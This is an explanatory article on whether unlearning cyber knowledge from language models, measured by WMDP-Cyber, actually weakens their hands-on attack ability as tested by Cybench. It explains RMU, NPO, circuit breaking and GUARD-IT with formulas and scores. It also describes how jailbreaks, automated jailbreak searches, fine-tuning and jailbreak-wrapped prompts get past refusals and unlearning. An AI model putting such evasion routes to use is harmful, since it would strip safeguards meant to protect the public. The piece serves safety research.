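# Whether unlearning cyber knowledge reduces a model's hands-on attack capability

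## The question and the two kinds of test behind it

Machine unlearning methods change a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In cyber security, researchers apply these methods to large language models, hoping to make the models less useful to attackers. They usually judge the result with a multiple-choice test of security facts. If the model's accuracy drops to about the level of guessing while its scores on other subjects stay about the same, they infer that the model has become a weaker attacker.

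The best-known case comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test. The researchers applied their own unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy on the benchmark's four-option cyber questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

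Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They were more cautious about high scores, since a model may have the knowledge but be unable to combine it into a working sequence of steps. The inference from low scores needs examining, because an attack is a long series of actions on a live machine and the test contains no actions. To check whether unlearning also affected more dangerous material, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. Accuracy fell on those too, which gives some support for using the test to measure hazardous knowledge in biology. This result is not evidence about breaking into computers, and the paper contains no experiment in which an unlearned model tried to do so.

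### Why developers want a model to forget

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and users have found many ways of wording a request ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the test, explains that unlearning aims to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model entirely, so that even a successful jailbreak cannot extract it.

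The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains the material the model should forget, and the retain set contains texts on which it should behave as before. For cyber security, Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms related to offensive hacking, then had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail and kept those rated 9 or higher. The released version, listed on Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, holds about 1,000 texts. For the retain set they used ordinary Wikipedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what they were trying to remove. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) shares much of the field's definition of the ideal outcome, which is a model that behaves like one trained without the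 forget set.

Li and colleagues mainly had in mind closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and lets customers query. The case for unlearning looks even stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls a developer gives up by releasing a model this way. A company that serves a closed model can filter requests and answers, monitor accounts for misuse, and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Anyone with a copy can switch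 off the filters, and the developer has no general way to see how the copy is used, so the developer controls little beyond what the model contains at release.

That explains the appeal, but open weights also expose unlearning to further training, an attack that closed models mostly escape. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warned that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse unlearning, and Li and colleagues found that training on the cyber forget set restored the test score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, recommends investing in unlearning but describes it as early-stage and technically demanding.

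An alternative approach, data filtering, leaves hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied biological hazards, reports that filtered models withstood tampering more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, such as offensive hacking and defensive security.

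The same entanglement complicates unlearning, because a defender who looks for holes in a company's network needs much of the knowledge an intruder needs. Li and colleagues proposed serving the unlearned model to the general public and keeping the unrestricted one for approved users such as security professionals. That arrangement doesn't work with open weights, because everyone downloads the same file. Removing cyber knowledge from an open-weight model therefore hurts defenders too, and is justified only if attackers lose something that matters to them.

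### The knowledge test: WMDP-Cyber

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has parts on biology, chemistry and cyber security, the last of which is called WMDP-Cyber. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the benchmark with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners, at a cost of over $200,000. Academics and consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

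The Center for AI Safety announced the full benchmark with 4,157 questions, but it now has 3,668. According to the copy of the project's README held by Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers revised it on April 23, 2024, removing some cyber questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. The remaining questions include 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber security, and *ICCU* (2026), a recent unlearning paper, uses the same split. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

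The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack, with a block of background knowledge alongside.

| Part of the test | What it concerns | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | General security concepts | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target | 20 |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Finding flaws and writing code that exploits them | 1,242 |
| Exploitation | Launching the exploit against the target | 272 |
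| Post-exploitation | Keeping control of a compromised machine unnoticed | 182 |

Li and colleagues deliberately assigned more than 60% of the questions to the middle stage. Their reason was that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it (code or input that turns the flaw into unauthorized control) takes great skill and sometimes years, but much less skilled people can use the exploit once someone packages it in a toolkit. Many questions at this stage require the model to interpret low-level processor instructions, source code functions, captured network traffic or similar material. This takes some ability to read code and data as well as factual recall, so "knowledge score" is a slightly loose name for the result.

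Other questions are milder. Li and colleagues say that some test whether the model knows what a well-known security tool is used for, the sort of thing a tool's documentation explains.

Some of this mildness is deliberate, because a public list of truly dangerous questions with the right answers marked would help the people it was meant to hinder. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general computer security, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, which they want a model to keep. The highest is the ability to attack something like a power grid, which they want removed and would not publish questions about. The questions come from the middle level, which covers precursors such as reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from its finished form. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of infecting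 machines, and they reason that a model without knowledge of these parts should struggle to build the whole.

This is a sensible way to publish a test safely, but it makes the test a proxy by design. Reading a low score as a loss of attack capability means assuming that a model which fails the milder questions also lacks the dangerous knowledge, and that it cannot attack well without that knowledge. Li and colleagues offered the 122 withheld biology questions as evidence for the first assumption, but had only the argument about parts for the second.

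To score the model, a program presents each question once and records which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability. The model has no tools and gets no feedback.

### The hands-on test: Cybench

Capture-the-flag exercises are an old way of teaching and testing people's security skills. The organizers set up a computer system with one or more deliberate weaknesses and hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can reach it. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions to test language models. The tasks cover web security, cryptography, reverse engineering and other specialties. Human teams had already competed on them, so the fastest team's solving time provides a measure of each task's difficulty. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

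A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt a task like this it must run as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a command line, a code interpreter or web search. In Cybench, the model writes a response that includes a command. The surrounding software runs that command on a Linux machine stocked with security tools and adds the output to the agent's memory, which the model reads before choosing the next command. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 15 rounds.

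One of the tasks, MOTP, involves a website that protects its login with one-time passwords. The agent receives a copy of the site's source code containing a dummy flag, and a network connection to a running version that holds the real one. It starts by listing the files and reading those that look relevant. These contain a username and password that the programmers left exposed, and a mistake in how the site checks the one-time passwords. The agent must write a request that exploits both and send it to the live site. The first attempt may well return an error, in which case the agent can read the error, look at the code again, and send a revised request. The agent scores 1 if the site returns the flag and 0 otherwise, regardless of how much it understood.

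Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks in a guided form, with a series of short questions leading up to the flag. In one run on the MOTP task, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer when asked which file contained the password-checking mistake, but it then identified the faulty operation in that file and captured the flag. The next question had named the file, so the model had help. Although this is a single run, it shows that a model can answer a question about an attack incorrectly and still complete the attack when the missing information is supplied.

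The result of such a test is a solve rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. Solve rates mean little without the number of attempts. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks unaided with one attempt at each, and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three. These 2024 figures are now only of historical interest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open coding model, is more generous and counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt.

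That assessment also lists accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, under a separate heading from the agent's results. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) separates three measures: security knowledge, capture-the-flag solving, and the writing of exploits that verifiably work. Its rationale is that verified exploitation distinguishes models that can weaponize weaknesses from those that only understand them. Research on unlearning commonly treats security knowledge as a substitute for the other two measures, although evaluators of dangerous capabilities already assess them separately.

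Capture-the-flag tasks are proxies for real attack capability too. Each usually tests one skill in a self-contained setting, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together. Some tasks are also more like puzzles than professional hacking. But they require the model to complete an attack, which is the ability in dispute.

### Where the inference can fail

Between a fall in the knowledge score and a weaker attacker there are four places where the reasoning may break.

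A model's multiple-choice score may not accurately reflect what unlearning removed. The model can do badly because unlearning disturbed how it handles that kind of text, and the questions may cover the wrong material.

The knowledge may survive in the weights after unlearning. With some methods it certainly does. Turani and colleagues steer the model's internal activity while it runs but leave its weights unchanged, and they state that the forgotten content is still there. RMU changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

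Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test, an agent may also gain knowledge it lacks while it works. It can search the web, read a tool's manual, or try something and learn from the error message.

Finally, the attack may not have required the knowledge at all. In MOTP, the agent had the site's source code, and most of the task was reading carefully, writing a little code and persisting. Unlearning methods are designed to preserve these general programming abilities.

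## How unlearning methods lower the score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text and serve as input to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Unlearning methods either disrupt the activations that hazardous text produces or lower the probability the model assigns to that text.

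### RMU: disrupting the activations

RMU changes a model's activations. The developer freezes one copy of the model and trains another. They pick a fairly early layer, $\ell$ (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B), and draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which is a random direction in the space of possible activations and stays fixed throughout training.

On text from the forget set, training pushes the activations toward that direction. Li and colleagues define the forget loss as

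$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such texts. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations that the model being trained produces at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the target activations. The expression between the double bars is the gap between the activations and the target, and the loss is the average of its squared length.

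On text from the retain set, training holds the activations close to those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbols have the same meanings for a retain-set text $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ stands for the frozen copy's activations at the same layer. The full loss adds the two, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets how much the developer cares about preserving ordinary behavior:

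$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training then changes the weights in small steps to reduce this sum. Li and colleagues adjusted only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. They set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and $c$ to 300 and $\alpha$ to 350 for the larger Yi-34B. To remove biology and cyber knowledge together, they alternated between the two subjects.

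The target $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the same for every hazardous text, whether the text is a guide to extracting a device's firmware or an explanation of how to get past a firewall, and it is unrelated to the content of either. The loss therefore doesn't single out any particular fact for removal. According to Li and colleagues, the method works because later layers have trouble processing the enlarged activations. Their first version, called CUT, steered the activations in a "novice-like" direction, as if the model were a beginner in the subject. They replaced this direction with a random one after further experiments showed that the effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction didn't matter.

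After RMU, a model responds to hazardous prompts with gibberish. Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B one question about biology and one about exploiting a web browser. The original model refused both, but an automated search for jailbreak text got it to answer within 50 steps. After RMU, the same search ran for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours, and the reply to the browser question was still a run of commas and stray letters. Two prompts are a small sample, but a model that had never seen the forget set would more likely give a fluent wrong answer than gibberish.

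### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent is a simpler approach that works on the probabilities. A model originally learns by predicting the next token across a huge collection of text, and training changes its weights to make those predictions better. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set and changes the weights to make the predictions worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

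$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt or a stretch of text, $y$ is what follows it in the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$.

The logarithm of a passage's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training never reaches a point where the passage counts as forgotten. It keeps pushing just as hard on passages the model can no longer produce, and the damage spreads to the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. For example, in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget biographies of invented authors. When they asked what one author's parents did for a living, the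 model repeated the word "always" over and over.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), gradient ascent sends the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' remedy for the collapse. It compares the model's current probability for a passage with the original model's probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

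$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The added 1 stops this loss from falling below zero and makes the training steps smaller as a passage's probability falls. If $r$ is the ratio of the current probability to the original one, NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1, so the methods behave alike. With $\beta$ set to 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.18 when the probability reaches a tenth of its original value. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

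NPO's weakness is that it targets particular wordings. Li, Wang and colleagues used NPO to make another model forget which language an invented author wrote in. When asked, the model no longer produced the original sentence, but it still replied that she mainly writes in English. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering one raises others, and close paraphrases gain the most. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore add the model's own most confident answers to the material it should forget. Their examples are invented biographies, but a fact about a security tool can also be worded in many ways.

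Researchers usually combine either method with a retain term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict retain-set text well.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking returns to the activations and builds on RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, objected that pushing activations toward a random vector takes a lot of tuning. The very different values of $c$ for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B bear them out. They also thought a random target was unnecessary. What matters is that the new activations are useless for whatever the old ones were doing, so they trained the model to make the two perpendicular:

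$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}\rVert}\right)$$

$\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ are the original and the retrained model's activations on the same harmful text. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss takes the maximum of this similarity and 0, so it stops pushing the vectors apart once they are perpendicular. A retain loss much like RMU's preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. Its weight rises from zero during training while the weight on the circuit-breaking loss falls by half, so the early steps mostly disrupt the activations on harmful text and the later steps also repair damage to the model's behavior on ordinary text.

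Zou and colleagues wanted to prevent harmful answers in general, and measured how often jailbreaks worked. Averaged over ten test conditions, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. These effects are large, but jailbreak success is a different measure from the knowledge score, since a model can stop giving harmful answers and still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. However, circuit breaking acts on harmful text as the model processes it, so it might also interfere when a user supplies the hazardous information in the prompt.

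### Redirection while the model runs

Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, requires no training. In a one-time preparation step, a small separate model sorts the forget-set texts into groups by topic. The developer then records the main model's average activations at one early layer for each group and for the retain set.

When a user sends a query, the small model compares it with each topic group. If the query resembles none of them closely enough, the main model answers as usual. Otherwise the software combines the averages of the matching groups, removes the part they share with the retain set, and scales the remainder to a typical size to give a vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. It then replaces the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer with

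$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - a\,\hat{\mathbf{v}})\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h} - a\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the change. The subtraction turns the activations away from the forbidden topic, and the fraction restores their original length. This is nearly the reverse of RMU. RMU works by enlarging activations until later layers can't use them, whereas Turani and colleagues keep the length fixed so that later layers go on working normally.

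GUARD-IT protects only models that stay on the developer's servers. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the redirection step, whereas undoing a change to the weights takes at least some further training. The redirection also depends on the comparison with the topic groups. On the invented-author benchmark, wrapping the forbidden questions in jailbreak text reduced the share that triggered the redirection from 86% to 74%. An agent's input mixes source code, error messages and command output, and could look even less like the forget set than those wrapped questions did.

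### The published scores

Li and colleagues reported RMU's results in 2024 for three open-weight models. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent before and after unlearning.

| Model | Parameters | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
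| Mixtral-8x7B | about 47 billion | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a clear advance at the time. The best of three older methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered the cyber score only to 35.0%, and it also lowered MMLU to 40.7%.

The last column shows that Yi-34B lost 38 points on MMLU's computer security questions, which test introductory knowledge that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. There was much less damage outside security. Accuracy on college computer science changed by one point for Zephyr-7B, fell by six for Yi-34B and rose by three for Mixtral-8x7B. Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the researchers had not tried to unlearn, fell by about three points at most. RMU seems to have disrupted how the models handle security as a subject, including the harmless parts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "unlearns too much", and they partly blame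 the retain set of Wikipedia articles, which gives the method no information about where hazardous security knowledge ends and ordinary security knowledge begins.

Later methods do better on both counts. With GUARD-IT, Turani and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an even lower WMDP-Cyber score with a method that changes the model's weights. The method penalizes training steps in which forgetting and retaining conflict, and it trains the model to withstand internal disturbances that might restore the forgotten material. The table compares results from 2025 and 2026 on Zephyr-7B, in percent.

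| Method | Reported by | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent alone | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 29.9 | 57.5 |
| NPO with a retain term | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | Li, Wang and colleagues | 30 | 44 |
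| RMU | Li, Wang and colleagues | 27 | 55 |
| GUARD-IT | Turani and colleagues | 26.47 | 58.05 |
| AGTAO | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 25.3 | 58.3 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent alone, the model scores close to guessing on cyber questions because it scores close to guessing on everything. A low cyber score is therefore informative only alongside the model's score on other subjects.

The two NPO rows differ widely, although the model and general recipe are the same. In one paper, NPO removed no measurable knowledge. In the other, it lowered the cyber score from 45% to 30%, three quarters of the way to guessing, and MMLU from 58% to 44%. The most likely reason is a difference in training settings, such as the number of steps and the weight on the retain term, which affect how much the method changes the model.

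RMU's results vary too. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that trains a model to give chosen safe responses. The method lowered the cyber score from 44.7% to 27.7% and kept MMLU at 57.5%. The paper's version of RMU scored 26.6% on the cyber questions but only 23.0% on MMLU, and its version of gradient ascent got the same two scores. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely unless both models broke down in the same way, probably by choosing the same letter for every question. A published score therefore describes one training run with particular settings, and the method's name alone is a poor guide to how the model was affected.

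Most of this work, including *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026), still uses Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a variant of NPO brought Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score down to 28.9%, and adding a loss term lowered it further to 26.0%. The score was harder to lower on a somewhat newer model, Gemma 2 9B. It fell from 58% to 37% in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), still well above chance.

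GPT-4o, a far stronger model than Zephyr-7B, failed at most of Cybench's tasks, so Zephyr-7B probably had very little hands-on ability for unlearning to remove. Even if unlearning worked perfectly on Zephyr-7B as measured by a knowledge test, that would not show how the same method affects a capable agent.

### What the objectives leave out

RMU and circuit breaking measure how far activations have moved, gradient ascent and NPO measure the probability of a text, and GUARD-IT shifts activations according to the topic of a query. None of these formulas includes a term for success at a hands-on task. The model never issues a command, receives an error message or tries an exploit during training, so the procedure doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at attacking.

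The formulas contain no term for the WMDP score either. Li and colleagues trained on texts about hacking rather than on the test questions because they wanted a method that would generalize from a limited sample. The score therefore falls as a side effect of training on those texts, and hands-on ability could fall the same way. The drop in ability could also be larger than one would infer from the score. RMU's retain loss protects the model's handling of Wikipedia articles, but an agent at work reads mostly code and terminal output, some of which resembles the forget set.

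Researchers do use the test score to choose among candidate models. Li and colleagues ran RMU on different layers and for different lengths of training, then compared the results by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. They did not rank the candidates by how many capture-the-flag tasks each one solved, so the settings they published are the ones that gave the best multiple-choice results.

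## Three views on what a lower score shows

Li and colleagues chose their settings by test score because they took a low score to mean that the model had lost something attackers need. Some critics think the model still has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Others think an attacker could manage without the knowledge, so even deleting it completely would achieve little.

### Unlearning removes an ingredient of attack

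The case for unlearning comes from Li and colleagues and from developers of later methods. It runs as follows.

1. An attack on a computer system requires specific knowledge, such as how to find a flaw, build a payload and get it onto the target machine. (Critics who trace attacks to general programming skill deny this.)
2. The questions in WMDP-Cyber cover that knowledge, or knowledge so close to it that a model can hardly lose one and keep the other.
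3. If the score falls to near chance while scores on other subjects hold steady, the model can no longer use the knowledge. (Critics who think unlearning only hides knowledge deny this.)
4. The person using the model cannot easily supply what is missing.

Therefore the model has become less useful to attackers, above all to unskilled ones.

Work outside unlearning research also supports the idea that hacking draws on its own body of knowledge. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* uses questions from WMDP-Cyber and similar tests to measure "offensive expertise rather than generic programming skill". Li and colleagues apply the idea to the parts of a cyberweapon and write that "excising knowledge of components will reduce hazards". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI helped build WMDP-Cyber, went further in 2024, telling TIME that a sufficiently low score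 makes it "very likely" that a system is safe.

Li and colleagues expect unlearning to reduce cyberattacks by low-skilled people in particular. An expert who notices that the model has a fact wrong can correct it, but a beginner can't tell what is missing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers contributed almost no security knowledge, so the model must have had it already or worked it out during the night, and the argument for unlearning assumes that it already had most of it.

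In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers rather than unskilled ones. They expect these attackers to use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale. Such attackers can fill gaps in a model's knowledge themselves. If this view is right, unlearning could still prevent many ordinary attacks, but it would help least against the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

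Li and colleagues concede a good deal:

- Multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in larger, end-to-end evaluations. They also don't test whether a model would give an attacker useful information at the right moment.
- The questions are fixed, while threats change. Relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".
- Anyone who can download a model's weights can easily put the knowledge back.
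- Most security knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers. Biology has some mostly offensive knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programs, so Li and colleagues suggest that the biology part of the benchmark may be the most useful one for reducing risk through unlearning.

The last concession matters most here because it means even the test's inventors had more confidence in unlearning for biology than for cyber security. Later work is consistent with this. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous passages in the training text instead of erasing the knowledge. In the biology experiments, general Wikipedia text was enough to protect the model's ordinary behavior. For cyber security, the researchers added 4,173 security documents because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous material, and the model would otherwise refuse too many legitimate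 questions.

Li and colleagues overstate their results in one place. They claim to demonstrate empirically that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but the evidence they cite is the experiment with the withheld biology questions, in which nobody tried to misuse a model.

### Unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised the other main doubt as soon as the benchmark appeared. She told TIME that testing whether a model answers questions is easy, but may not show whether the information is gone from the model. Researchers have since developed her doubt into a full argument.

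1. The knowledge score records how a model answers ordinary questions.
2. A model can have knowledge that it doesn't show when someone asks it ordinary questions.
3. Present unlearning methods leave much of the hazardous knowledge in the weights. (Developers who claim durable removal deny this.)
4. An attacker with enough skill or access can bring that knowledge back into use. (Developers of closed models deny this for their own customers.)

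Therefore a low score describes the model's behavior under test conditions and is not evidence that a determined attacker has lost anything.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods based on fine-tuning or simple changes to the weights "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities", so the capabilities can resurface when someone modifies the model or gives it unusual input. They also cite an analysis which found that much of the effect of methods like RMU comes from noise that the model adds to its own activations when it detects hazardous text. Such noise would be a better explanation than lost knowledge for the gibberish Li and colleagues observed.

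Barez and colleagues think unlearning suits privacy best, where the developer can identify the particular records about particular people that need removing, whereas hacking ability has no such list of records. For safety uses, they want evaluators to also check whether a model can rebuild a removed capability by indirect means, whether its remaining knowledge can combine to recreate the harm, and whether the removal withstands deliberate attempts to reverse it. A fixed set of multiple-choice questions tests none of these. Their paper is a review with no new experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it cites.

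Shankar and colleagues turned the distinction between hiding and deleting knowledge into a framework with three levels. Each level describes how deeply unlearning has changed a model and which attackers the change can stop.

| Level | State of the model | Attackers it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral suppression | It no longer produces the forgotten content when someone asks in the ordinary way, but the knowledge may remain in its weights | People who can only send prompts and who don't search hard for a way around |
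| Representation-level attenuation | Its internal traces of the content are weaker, though partial recovery may be possible | None reliably, but it raises the cost for people who also know the model's design or how the developer unlearned it |
| True forgetting | Its behavior and internal representations match those of a model trained without the forget set | Everyone, including people with full access to the weights |

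Shankar and colleagues then argue that the level required depends on the content. Suppression is enough for copyrighted text, because the harm comes from the model reproducing it word for word. Hazardous knowledge, including attack techniques, requires true forgetting, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. They conclude that good results on standard benchmarks show only suppression under restricted conditions. They compare calling that security to running a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) that checks whether a lock is engaged but never tries to pick it.

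The framework is useful, but by the literal definition of its top level, true forgetting, a model could forget the forget set and remain as knowledgeable as before. The WMDP cyber forget set has about 1,000 texts. A model trained on everything except those texts would still have learned from many others on the same subjects, so its knowledge score would probably hardly change. True forgetting can protect people only if the forget set represents all the text from which a model could learn the subject. The standard then becomes a model that never learned the subject, which data filtering aims to produce.

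True forgetting is also more than some uses require. Shankar and colleagues themselves say that suppression holds against a casual user who can only send prompts, and many customers of a closed model fit that description. A company might reasonably value a measure that stops them, provided it doesn't claim the measure would also stop a determined attacker.

Developers of unlearning methods have answered in two ways. Li and colleagues defended their results, calling RMU robust because neither simple classifiers trained on the model's activations nor an automated jailbreak search could recover the knowledge. This claim is stronger than their acknowledgement elsewhere in the paper that RMU may obscure knowledge. The other answer is to accept the criticism and build a more durable method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calls the durable removal of hazardous knowledge, including knowledge of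 cyberweapons, a "safety-critical requirement" and reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model. It introduces a method meant to survive compression, but its experiments use only multiple-choice questions, and it acknowledges that open-ended formats need further testing.

Even if the critics are right that the knowledge remains in the weights, an unlearned model may attack less well than before. The model may be unable to use knowledge during a task that a skilled researcher could recover from it. For example, an agent that produces gibberish whenever it reads about exploits will attack poorly until someone fixes that problem.

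### Attacks depend on general skill

The most sweeping objection is that a model would keep most of its attack capability even if unlearning really did remove the cyber knowledge from its weights.

1. Breaking into a system consists mostly of reading code, guessing where it fails, running something, reading the result and trying again. (Defenders of unlearning deny that this is enough without specific knowledge.)
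2. These are general programming abilities, which unlearning methods preserve on purpose.
3. An agent can derive the specific facts it needs from what it still knows, or read them in its input. (Defenders of unlearning doubt this for hard targets and unskilled users.)

Therefore deleting the hazardous knowledge would not make the agent a much weaker attacker.

Several authors have contributed to this argument. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capability. A piece of knowledge, such as a fact, may be stored in one part of a model, whereas a capability arises from many pieces combined, often across subjects, and can emerge even when every piece is harmless. Their example for cyber security is "reconstructing security exploits by combining basic programming concepts". They present this as a possibility that evaluators should check and do not report a model doing it.

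*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why even perfect deletion may not be enough. Its example is a model that has learned six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If the developer completely deletes the concept of a tiger, the features have to stay, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user who describes a tiger therefore gives the model everything it needs to reason about tigers again.

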